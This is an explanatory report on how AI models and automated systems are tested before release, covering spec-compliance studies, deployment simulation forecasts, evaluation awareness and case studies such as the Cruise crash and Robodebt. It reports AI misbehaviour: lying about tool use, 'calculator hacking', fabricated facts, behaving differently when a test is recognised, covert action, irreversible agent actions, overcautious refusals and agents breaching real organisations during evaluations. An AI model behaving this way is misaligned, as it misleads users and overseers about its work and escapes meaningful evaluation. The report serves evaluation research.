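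Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. For each request, a Claude model wrote a scale of possible answers, from 0 (strongly opposes a value) to 6 (strongly favours it), and the researchers used it to score all twelve answers. They measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the scores on whichever of the two values divided the models more. The threshold for high disagreement was 1.5, which is the standard deviation when six models score 5 and six score 2. At least two models differed significantly on over 220,000 requests, and most of the models diverged markedly on over 70,000.

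Models from four companies with different rules can be expected to diverge somewhat. Comparing five OpenAI models was more useful because OpenAI had trained them all to comply with the same *Model Spec*. Three judge models read the whole document and decided by majority whether each answer complied. If the five models give very different answers and all of the answers break the *Model Spec*, there may be no acceptable answer.

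All five answers failed on 1.1% of requests in a random sample of 1,000, and on 5.1% in a sample where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly. This share rose with the degree of disagreement, from 0.7% at the low end to 9.7% at the high end.

Part of this increase may arise simply because hard requests cause both disagreement and mistakes. The share of requests on which at least one model failed also rose, from 23.9% in the random sample to 82.1% in the high-disagreement sample. Even where the models disagreed most, the judges accepted at least one answer to about nine requests in ten. Disagreement is therefore best used to choose which requests people should read.

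Reading the test cases turned up faults in the rules. Some users asked for information that could be dangerous but also has legitimate research uses. Refusing these requests breaks the principle of assuming best intentions, but answering them breaks a safety restriction. Another request asked whether an internet company should charge poorer regions less. One model's answer emphasized fairness and another's emphasized the market. The judges found that neither answer was objective, although what would count as objective here is debatable.

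The *Model Spec* can also be too vague to separate good answers from poor ones. When a user wanted to build a weapon for self-defence, every OpenAI model refused to explain how to make a gun and the judges passed them all, though only some of the models suggested safer ways to stay protected.

Searching only for requests on which models disagree would miss the faults they share. All the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, even though under the *Model Spec* they should present views from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion, and it includes a similar example about a tobacco company. The researchers found this case by looking for requests on which all five models had failed with similar answers.

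### How far did the judges agree?

The judges were Claude 4 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, which was also one of the five models under test. Across 5,000 answers, Claude flagged 48.1% as problematic, Gemini 36.5% and o3 35.5%. On average, two judges agreed about 72% of the time. Judges who each flagged 40% of answers at random would agree 52% of the time, so the three got only about 42% of the way from chance to perfect agreement (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42).

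In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and a model supplied one. o3 rated the answer compliant because it contained nothing false. Claude rated it non-compliant because leaving out two well-established theories made the curriculum inaccurate. Zhang and colleagues checked such cases and attribute most of them to different readings of the *Model Spec*, not to oversights by a judge. If they are right, most of these disagreements can be traced to passages that need clearer wording.

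The number of violations depends heavily on how the judges' verdicts are combined. By majority vote, all five models failed on 9.7% of the requests with the highest disagreement. The figure rises to 49.4% if one judge's objection is enough to fail an answer.

Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that they drew the list of values from Claude's conversations and scored disagreement mainly with Claude models, and that either choice could bias the results. Models can also diverge because of their training data, even where the rules are clear.

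The retailer could try the same method on a small scale. Suppose its instructions tell the refund agent to settle complaints in one conversation and also to refer doubtful claims to an employee. A customer reports a broken lamp but has no camera. If the agent pays in half of 20 runs and refers the claim in the rest, the retailer should probably decide which instruction takes priority before testing anything else.

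### Does the model follow the rules?

*How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* (2026) audits models against two documents: Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave, and OpenAI's *Model Spec*. The audit has five steps:

1. Split each document into statements that testers can check separately. This produced 205 for Anthropic and 197 for OpenAI.
2. Use Petri, an automated testing tool, to put the model under pressure in conversations of several turns.
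3. Search separately for simple failures that occur in a single reply, which Petri can miss.
4. Check each suspicious conversation against the original document.
5. Compare the findings with the company's own published test report.

Anthropic (2025) released Petri, an open-source tool that uses AI agents to test a model's behaviour in many invented scenarios. In its first trial, on 14 models, it drew out deception, attempts to undermine human oversight, and help with misuse.

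The audit covered seven models for each document and found large improvements. On Anthropic's constitution, the violation rate fell from 15.0% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 2.0% for Sonnet 4.6. On the *Model Spec*, it fell from 11.7% for GPT-4o to 3.6% for GPT-5.2, and the severity of the worst violation fell from 10 to 7 on a ten-point scale. These rates are not a sound basis for ranking the two companies, because one document may be harder to follow than the other.

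A low average can also hide a serious weakness. If testers tried all 205 of Anthropic's statements equally often, a model that always broke four of them and no others would have a violation rate of 2.0%. The failures that remained in the audit clustered in a few areas. Models with an assigned persona had trouble when users asked whether they were talking to an AI, agents took irreversible actions, and models invented precise-looking figures. A company that uses a refund agent should care more about the irreversible actions than about the average.

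Testing statements one by one can also miss violations that occur only when principles conflict. Zhang and colleagues argue that many violations result from such conflicts. The audit's longer conversations may reveal some of these conflicts, but a list of single statements doesn't ensure that testers will try the important combinations.

OpenAI's own tests give higher failure rates than the audit. Its Model Spec Evals found overall compliance of 72% for GPT-4o, 80% for o3, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. GPT-4o therefore fell short 28% of the time, compared with 11.7% in the audit. OpenAI measured ideal behaviour, including personality and tone, while the audit looked for violations under pressure. Both sets of results suggest that newer models comply better than GPT-4o, but the percentages mean little apart from the tests that produced them.

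Outsiders also cannot rely on user complaints to fill the gaps. *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, points out that people may not notice when a model has manipulated them. It also warns that tight deadlines could lower the quality of a company's evaluations.

### How often will the model misbehave in use?

The requests in both kinds of test are unusually difficult, so the resulting failure rates don't apply to ordinary use. In June 2026 OpenAI published a method for estimating those, called Deployment Simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how it works:

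1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Use a language model with fixed instructions to count each listed kind. If it finds 20 cases in 100,000 replies, the forecast for use is 20 per 100,000.
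5. After release, apply the same instructions to real conversations with the new model, and compare the results with the forecast.

The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, across four releases from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. The researchers tracked 20 categories. Eleven concern content that OpenAI disallows, such as help with violent crime, and nine concern reasoning or conduct, such as lying about the result of a search. The researchers removed identifying information and used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded business accounts and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts may not hold for those.

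An accurate forecast of how often a model will break a rule does not show that the rule is right. The retailer could replay old requests and correctly predict that its agent will pay ten claims in 100,000 without the required photograph, but still not know whether requiring a photograph is fair to blind customers.

### What the forecasts got right

OpenAI's older tests use prompts that previously caused models to misbehave. These tests exist for nine of the 20 categories, which gives 27 comparisons across three releases. In 13 of them, the rate in real use changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment Simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, and the older tests predicted seven.

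Three of the six changes that the older tests missed concerned extremist content. No model had produced any in those tests, so the tests predicted no change each time. Tests that find no failures are little help in comparing models, but a larger sample of ordinary conversations can avoid this problem. In the other 14 comparisons, where the rate changed less, the older tests did slightly better, with nine correct predictions against eight.

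To judge whether the new model was better or worse than the old one, Williams and colleagues compared the two models' simulated rates. This removes some errors, because a simulator that always reports half the true rate will still correctly show which model's rate is higher.

Forecasting the rate itself is harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, with half the errors larger than that. If the true rate is 10 per 100,000, a forecast off by a factor of 1.5 would be either 15 or about 6.7 per 100,000.

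The method can also reveal new kinds of misbehaviour. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, which OpenAI calls calculator hacking. The researchers later ran their automatic search on a simulation of GPT-5.1's release and found this behaviour, so OpenAI could have known about it beforehand. However, this is a single example of a fairly common behaviour, found in hindsight. The search could miss rarer ones, and the sample size also limits what it can find, for the reasons given in the discussion of clean runs.

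### What the forecasts got wrong

A company could skip the simulation and assume that each rate will match the previous model's. For GPT-5.4, Deployment Simulation was more accurate than this assumption in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the simulation about two times in three.

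The table shows six of the 20 forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lying about tools** | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| **Help with violent wrongdoing** | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| **Hateful content** | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| **Encouraging emotional reliance** | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| **Fabricated facts** | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
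| **Calculator hacking** | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools was a success, because assuming no change would have missed a threefold increase. The forecast for calculator hacking was 21 times too low, whereas assuming no change would have been wrong by a factor of only about three. The score of 12 out of 13 excludes this miss because it covers only disallowed content. Across all categories, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of large changes 84% of the time.

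Williams and colleagues reply that many rates hardly changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which favours the assumption of no change. The simulation was closer than that assumption in eight of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but in only three of the other nine. Large changes matter most for a decision about release, but a company cannot know beforehand which rates will change.

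A company could instead act on the forecasts that differ most from the previous model's rates. In six categories, the forecast for GPT-5.4 differed from GPT-5.2's actual rate by roughly a factor of two or more. Four of those rates then moved in the forecast direction, but the rates for fabricated facts and calculator hacking rose when the forecasts implied a fall. A company that relaxed its precautions because of those two forecasts would have made a mistake.

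The timing of the forecasts also weakens the evidence. OpenAI's summary calls the GPT-5.4 predictions pre-registered, meaning that the researchers recorded them before they could know the results. Williams and colleagues registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then improved the simulator and registered new forecasts on 20 April. The model had been released by then, but they report that no one on the team had looked at the outcomes.

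The researchers corrected two errors after seeing the outcomes, one in the estimates from the older tests and one in a GPT-5.2 rate. Both corrections made their method look worse. The final forecasts beat the rates estimated from the older tests in six of nine categories (p = 0.047), but the researchers say this result should not count as confirmation. The forecasts made before the release did not significantly beat either alternative.

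### Was the simulator wrong, or did the traffic change?

A forecast can fail because the simulator differs from the real service or because people start asking for different things. To separate the two causes, the researchers waited until GPT-5.4 was in use, then had it answer its own users' messages again in the simulator. The model and the conversations were the same as in real use, so any remaining difference had to come from the simulator or from chance. To measure the effect of changes in what people asked, they compared these new replies with GPT-5.4's replies to the older GPT-5.2 conversations.

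Suppose a behaviour occurs 30 times per 100,000 replies in real use. Replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations in the simulator produces it 10 times per 100,000, which is too low by a factor of three. Replaying the older conversations produces it 15 times, because those users happened to provoke the behaviour more often. The two errors partly cancel, so this forecast is too low by a factor of only two.

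For GPT-5.4, the simulator caused most of the largest errors. Without its faults, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main problem was a difference between the software that produced the simulated replies and the software that serves real users. They say they have since fixed it. Forecasts for later ChatGPT releases could show whether the fix worked.

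Changes in how people use the models may be harder to deal with. The researchers found that the rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more from week to week with the same model than from one model to the next. OpenAI also updated the models' standing instructions during those weeks, so the cause is uncertain. Sampling only the most recent conversations may help, but it can't show how people will use an ability that no earlier model had.

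### Simulating the tools that agents use

An agent's behaviour depends on what its tools return. A programming agent might read a file, change it, run a test and react to the error, and repeat this hundreds of times. Connecting an unreleased model to live systems would make the evaluation realistic, but the model could then do the damage that the evaluation is supposed to predict.

OpenAI had another language model invent the tools' responses instead. The researchers tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex, the company's programming agent. They gave the simulating model several aids:

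- the original session, so that the same command could return the same result
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which it could run commands safely
- a database of past commands and responses from other sessions
- access to network services that allowed it to read but not to change anything

GPT-5.4 then compared real and simulated versions of a session and tried to pick the real one. It picked the simulation 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, which is close to the 50% expected from guessing.

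This evidence is weaker than it first appears, because GPT-5.4 also simulated the tools and may have failed to detect its own habits. A session can also look realistic but lack the rare error message that would have led the agent to misbehave. The researchers therefore also had GPT-5.4 repeat its own past sessions with simulated tools, and it misbehaved at rates similar to those in the real sessions. That result is encouraging for the simulator, but it does not test a forecast for a new model, which may approach the task quite differently and require tool responses that no past session contains.

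### Can outsiders make the same forecasts?

OpenAI owns the model, the graders and the conversations used to check the forecasts. Nobody else can repeat the comparison without access to the private conversations, so the researchers tried WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users had received free access to ChatGPT in return for sharing what they wrote.

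The simulation's estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44 when it used 100,000 WildChat conversations, compared with 1.75 when it used OpenAI's recent data. It picked the better of two models in a given category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An outside auditor usually cannot read a model's private reasoning either. Hiding this reasoning from the grader raised the average error for misconduct categories from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, but the difference could be due to chance.

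Public chat data predicts the misbehaviour of agents much less accurately than average errors suggest. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories most closely tied to agents than in the others. This is unsurprising because about two thirds of the sampled conversations contained at most two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting. An auditor could use WildChat to study rude or dangerous replies in ordinary chat, but should not use it to predict whether an agent will lie about finishing a task.

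Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank models from four companies and compared the order with published results from Petri. For the 11 models in both rankings, the order was almost identical. This may mean that a model's behaviour in ordinary conversations predicts its behaviour when the stakes are high, or that Petri's overall scores mostly reflect ordinary failings, such as invented facts or excessive compliance, even though Petri targets dangerous behaviour. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is correct. If it is the second, a good overall Petri score provides less assurance about rare and serious failures than it appears to.

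### Can models tell when someone is testing them?

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read conversations and judge whether each was a test. It classified as tests 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of replayed ones, and 99% to 100% of those from standard evaluations. It relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to put the answer in a file called "solution.py".

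A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about being tested while it answers, so the researchers also searched the models' written reasoning. GPT-5.2 mentioned being in a test of its conduct in 0.018% of real conversations, 0.007% of replayed ones and 26.8% of tests designed to provoke scheming.

Replay seems to remove most of the signs of a test, but these figures come from the easiest case, in which GPT-5.2 continued its own earlier conversations. In a real forecast, a new model continues conversations that an older model began, and it might notice that the earlier replies don't sound like its own. In a forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, one participant said that models also sometimes suspect a test when a tool returns an error or a file changes unexpectedly, and that this happens in real use too.

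Independent research suggests that no single measure of evaluation awareness is enough. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports eight experiments on 37 openly available models. Only one of 15 correlations between the measures was statistically significant, so a model's score on one was usually a poor guide to its score on another. Even if a model classifies a replayed conversation as real, it may not behave as it would with a real user.

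*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activity of six open models and found that all of them distinguished tests from real use at some stage of processing. A model may therefore register the difference without mentioning it, so reading its reasoning may not show whether it has recognised a test either.

Researchers disagree about how much models change their behaviour when they recognise that they are being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Schoen and colleagues in which adding or removing thoughts about being in a test changed how often models acted covertly. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues' contrary finding that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are in a test. The effect may depend on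 the model and the kind of misbehaviour, so a company would have to measure it for each new model.

The uncertainty matters most for the audit of constitutions, which relies on invented scenarios. Anthropic has worked on making Petri's scenarios harder to recognise because a model that notices a test may behave more cautiously than it would in use. If newer models are better at noticing tests, that could explain some of the fall in violation rates from 15.0% to 2.0%. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that an outside evaluator declined to judge a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

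## What does simulation fail to show?

Simulation results can mislead if the model recognises that it is being tested. They can also mislead when the machine behaves exactly as it would in use, because the simulation's designers may have left out a situation or assumed that people and other machines would behave as they did before the machine was deployed. There are also questions about a rule that no simulation can answer.

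### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet. The investigation report that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator includes a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

The pedestrian had crossed against the signal and stopped in the lane next to the taxi's. A Nissan with a human driver hit her there at about 22 miles per hour and threw her into the taxi's path. The taxi then hit her at nearly 19 miles per hour and braked to a stop with her underneath.

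Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes the rule that applied next. After a collision, the software either kept the car where it was or pulled it over out of traffic. The choice depended on what the car had hit, where on the car the impact was, and how severe it seemed. Exponent reconstructed how the software made the wrong choice:

1. The sensors registered an impact. To locate it, the software used the positions of the objects it had been tracking just before.
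2. The pedestrian was lying in front of the bumper, where the car's own body largely blocked its lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Only her raised leg was in view, pointing towards the next lane.
3. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but for a side impact the software chose to pull over to the outermost lane.
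4. The car was already in the outermost lane. However, its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did not accept the position as a place to stop. The car moved off less than a tenth of a second after stopping.

The car stopped again because the pedestrian's legs made one wheel turn differently from the others, which the software treated as a malfunction. Koopman (2024) notes in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the car might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet.

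Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that contributed to the crash. The software no longer classified the object as a person, but this did not affect its response, because after a collision it treated anything other than a vehicle as a person. A test of how well the car recognises pedestrians would therefore have missed the cause of the dragging.

### Could simulation have revealed it?

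Engineers can simulate a person on the ground, a blocked sensor and a faulty map, but only if someone thinks to. According to Koopman, Cruise staff used terms such as "insane hypothetical" when discussing tracking a pedestrian through an impact like this one. He argues that developers' sense of what is reasonable should not override methodical safety engineering.

The software had a similar gap. Before the crash, it checked whether the Nissan or the pedestrian would enter the taxi's path, but not whether they would hit each other. If a simulator's road users never collide with one another, no such collision can throw someone in front of the tested car. Li and colleagues restrict their tests to conditions in which everyone else obeys traffic law. That makes it easier to assign fault, but it would exclude this crash, in which the police cited both the pedestrian and the Nissan's driver.

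Simulation was useful once Cruise knew what to look for. The company spent about three weeks searching old driving data and simulating comparable situations. It estimated that a collision that risked serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven just over five million miles before the crash without injuring a pedestrian. If the estimate is right, they had only a 5% to 39% chance of encountering the problem in that distance, so their clean record was weak evidence that the rule was safe.

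Cruise then changed its collision detection software and reported that the car would have stayed where it was with the update. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) covers 950 vehicle systems with software from October 2021 to October 2023, so the problem may have gone unnoticed for up to two years.

A different rule might have prevented the dragging even if nobody had foreseen the situation. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) suggests that a car should wait for remote confirmation before moving after a crash with a pedestrian. Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already pulling over. Under a rule to wait, the car would not have needed to work out where the pedestrian was. The rule could still fail if the car did not register a collision or if the remote worker misjudged the scene.

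Cruise commissioned both the investigation and Exponent's analysis, and blacked out parts of the analysis. Koopman recommends assuming that both present the company as favourably as possible. The account of the dragging is still fairly credible because it is unfavourable to Cruise.

### Waymo and the school buses

Failures can also occur in situations that any tester would think of. In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals, and must remain stopped. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, had designed its cars to do this and also to avoid blocking "priority vehicles", which include school buses.

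Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains how these two aims came into conflict. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Afterwards, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way, and drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. The feature for priority vehicles existed before the release but had not caused this behaviour until then.

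The software would have passed a simulated test that ended as soon as the car stopped. To find the fault, testers would have had to keep the simulation running and include whatever made the software treat the bus as waiting to move. Testing many situations is therefore not enough if each test covers only the first few seconds.

Waymo found the problem through monitoring on the road. The first known case occurred on 22 September, and engineers identified the cause in October while analysing an increase in such events. Between 5 and 17 November, the company updated all 3,067 affected vehicles so that they gave priority to staying stopped for the bus. It reported 12 citations related to the problem and no collisions.

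Waymo's cars continued to pass school buses after the update. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes a case in Austin on 12 January 2026. The car stopped correctly and asked a remote assistant whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. A simulation in which assistants always answer correctly would not reveal this failure. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

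According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the update had worked. Most of the incidents had occurred after Waymo finished installing it. This is concerning but does not prove that the update failed, because the period after it was much longer than the period before. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that the regulator also wants to identify what caused the later incidents. Some may have had a different cause, as the one in January apparently did.

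Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but a car can pass a bus illegally without getting one.

### People who adapt

Testers often base simulated drivers on recordings of real ones. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas explained why behaviour recorded under old rules may not continue under new ones. He was criticising the way economists fitted models to past data and then used them to compare policies. In simplified form, such a model is

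next state = F(current state, policy, θ, chance)

In the formula, θ stands for the numbers that describe how people behave, which economists estimated from past data. To forecast the effect of a new policy, they changed the policy and kept θ fixed. Lucas argued that people base their decisions partly on the policy they expect, so θ also depends on the policy and should be written θ(policy).

One of his examples is a tax credit for companies that invest. Suppose investment rose by 5% under a credit that companies expected to be permanent. If the government now offers a credit of the same size for one year only, companies may bring forward purchases they had planned for later. Investment could then rise by much more than 5% before slumping.

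For a driving simulator, θ could include the smallest gap in oncoming traffic that a driver will accept when turning. If drivers learn that automated cars always brake for them, they may accept smaller gaps. The simulator would underestimate how often the cars have to brake hard, even if it models the brakes accurately.

Soni, Reddy and colleagues measured such a change in a field experiment, *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles* (2022). Drivers accepted smaller gaps in front of a car they believed was automated than in front of one with a human driver. They also left less room when they moved back into the lane after overtaking it, but did not follow it more closely. At 14 metres per second, a gap half a second shorter leaves 7 metres less room.

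The experiment was small, and a person was secretly driving the "automated" car. It also measured only what people did shortly after meeting the car. Drivers who share the road with such cars for years may become bolder or more cautious.

Longer-term evidence comes from a simpler form of automation, anti-lock brakes, which automatically release and reapply the brakes to stop the wheels from locking. Aschenbrenner and Biehl (1994) compared Munich taxis with and without them over three years. The taxis with anti-lock brakes did not have fewer accidents overall, and their drivers braked sharply more often. The brakes worked, but a simulation that combined them with the drivers' old habits would have predicted a safety benefit that the taxi company did not get.

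Some recorded behaviour is still useful despite Lucas's argument. The friction of a wet road does not depend on what a car's software does, and people may not notice a small change in a rule. Engineers can also simulate drivers who exploit a cautious car, but they are guessing at the range of reactions until they observe people who have had time to get used to the rule.

### The stock-market crash of 6 May 2010

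Machines also react to one another. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indices that were already down by more than 4% fell by another 5% to 6% within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. Staff of the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission reconstructed the events in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

At 2:32 p.m., a fund company began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. If the market traded 10,000 contracts in one minute, the program would sell about 900 in the next. The rule seems cautious because the program sells more only when the market is busier.

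The rule relied on volume as a sign that there were plenty of buyers. But high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. This raised the volume without adding buyers who wanted to keep the contracts. If volume rises from 10,000 to 50,000 contracts a minute in this way, the program sells 4,500 a minute instead of 900, even though real demand has not increased.

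In one 14-second period, high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts, while their combined holdings rose by only about 200. The exchange's automatic safeguard then paused trading for five seconds, and the price then began to recover. The fund company's program finished selling in about 20 minutes. An earlier sale of the same size, paced by price and time as well as volume, had taken more than five hours.

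The disruption also spread to individual shares. Some trading firms had to quote a price, so they had posted offers at prices they did not expect anyone to accept, such as one cent. When the serious offers disappeared, computers traded at these prices. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier.

As with recorded traffic, a replay of earlier trading would probably have missed the problem with the 9% rule, because the program's sales could not have raised the trading volume that determined how fast it sold. To show the problem, a simulation would have needed to include other programs that bought and resold what the first program sold.

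The cause of the crash remains disputed. The exchange that handled the futures questioned how much the sale contributed, and US prosecutors later blamed a trader in London, Navinder Sarao, for adding to the instability with orders he intended to cancel. He pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing fake orders. Examining one program alone cannot test any of these explanations, because they all depend on how other traders reacted.

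### Simulated markets of AI agents

Microsoft Research's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) is a simulated market for studying how AI agents trade with each other before they do so with real money. Language models acted for 100 customers and 300 businesses, such as restaurants and home-repair firms. The customers' agents searched for businesses, exchanged messages with them, compared offers and paid. The researchers measured the value of what the customers received, minus the price.

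Under ideal search conditions, the best models came close to the highest possible value. Their results worsened when they had to search for businesses themselves and had more options to consider. All the models strongly favoured the first offer they received, so businesses gained 10 to 30 times as much advantage from answering quickly as from offering better quality. False credentials or planted instructions led some models to send money to dishonest businesses, while others mostly did not.

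The market simulation revealed how much it mattered which business answered first. Testers would have missed this if they had shown a single agent a complete list of offers. But the market was static, and its customers and businesses were invented. Real businesses would notice that faster replies win customers, and might spend money on speed instead of better service. They might also build up reputations, which could make cheating less profitable. The experiment did not show which of these effects would be stronger.

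The retailer with the refund agent could face a similar problem. Suppose tests show that the agent wrongly accepts 1% of false claims. A customer's own software agent could submit the same false claim 50 times in different words. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 39% (1 − 0.99⁵⁰), even though the refund agent's error rate is the same as in the tests. The retailer can easily simulate this once it thinks of customers who use agents, but it cannot know what those agents will be able to do next year.

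### Which trade-off is acceptable?

Even a perfect simulation would leave some decisions open, such as how much blocked traffic to accept to prevent a serious injury. Cruise's car pulled over because a stopped vehicle can block traffic and may cause another crash. Suppose its cars had a collision of any kind once every 50,000 miles, and staying put blocked a lane for ten minutes each time. Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury happens once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At those rates, a rule to stay put would block lanes for a total of 33 to 333 hours for each such collision in which it prevented the car from dragging someone.

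A simulator could make these figures more precise and include delayed ambulances and rear-end crashes, but it could not determine how many hours of blocked traffic are worth accepting to prevent one serious injury. Koopman considers a brief wait justified regardless of public pressure to keep traffic moving. Many people would probably agree, but this is a value judgement that better traffic data could not prove right or wrong.

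Somebody must also choose a standard of comparison, such as a human driver or the best that the machine's own brakes and computer allow. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver probably wouldn't have avoided the first collision with the pedestrian either. It also calculated that the taxi could have avoided her entirely if its software had ordered full braking when she landed in its lane, about 0.8 seconds before the impact. The software gave that order about half a second after she landed. Koopman criticises the analysis for switching between these standards.

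Before deciding on a recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. In the Austin case, six vehicles passed the bus, and only one was Waymo's. A simulation might show that Waymo's cars illegally pass school buses less often than people do. A regulator could accept that as an improvement, or insist that a company correct a known fault in thousands of cars even if human drivers are worse.

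Totals can also hide who bears the risk. If one rule injures ten passengers and another injures ten pedestrians, the totals are equal, but the passengers chose to get into the car. The company that writes the rule has a reason to favour passengers because they are its customers. A simulator can report injuries to each group separately, but whether the company may choose between the groups by itself is a question for law and politics.

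### When a test causes harm

A simulation is a safe place for a machine to fail only if the machine cannot affect anything outside it. OpenAI reported that agents in one of its security evaluations had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. These organisations had not agreed to take part in a test, and the evaluations harmed them before the results could help to protect anyone.

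The same can happen on a smaller scale. If the retailer's testers accidentally connect the refund agent to the live payment system and send it 500 false claims, the retailer loses real money on every claim that succeeds.

### What could better simulation change?

Better simulation can reduce the gaps caused by missing situations or poor models of behaviour, but it cannot settle questions of value or guarantee that a test harms nobody.

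| Blind spot | What better simulation could do | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| **Missing situations** | Continue each test after the first crash or stop, and add map errors, hidden people and mistaken assistants | Situations that nobody has thought of or recorded, and those too rare to sample |
| **People who adapt** | Try a range of reactions, including people who exploit the rule | How people really behave once they are used to it |
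| **Systems that react to each other** | Run many different programs together and let them learn | Other companies' secret programs, and those that do not exist yet |
| **Judgements of value** | Show the consequences of each option and who bears them | Which option is acceptable, and who may choose it |
| **Tests that cause harm** | Replace live services with imitations | Mistakes in separating the test from the outside world |

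## What can structured review find that simulation cannot?

Reviewers can find out whether a rule is legal, which simulation cannot do however many cases it runs. Their finding only helps if it reaches somebody who can stop the project. In an automated Australian scheme to recover welfare debts, the finding did not reach anyone with the power to do so.

### Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services (DHS) ran the scheme, known as Robodebt, from July 2015 to November 2019. According to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a financial regulator's summary of the official inquiry, DHS designed it to recover overpayments going back to 2010–11 and relied heavily on "income averaging". A person's benefit depended on their earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office often had only a total for a longer period, which the computer divided evenly between the fortnights.

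Suppose a student earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then earns nothing for the next 13 and claims a benefit of $600 a fortnight. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 a fortnight, so she is entitled to the full amount while she has no earnings. Averaging spreads her $26,000 over all 26 fortnights, at $1,000 each. At that income she would be entitled to only $150 a fortnight, so the computer calculates a debt of 13 × $450, or $5,850, even though she owes nothing.

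She had to prove this. According to inquiry report extracts published by Self-Employed Australia, a lobby group, people had to supply details contradicting the computer's figure. If they didn't, DHS automatically raised a debt and could add a 10% penalty. Staff had used averaging before, but only in limited circumstances and often when the person agreed that it matched their real income.

Testers could have run the calculation on a million records and confirmed that the computer divided correctly every time. If they had compared the results with payslips, they would also have found that many of the debts were wrong. They would still not have known whether DHS could lawfully base a debt on an average alone, even an accurate one.

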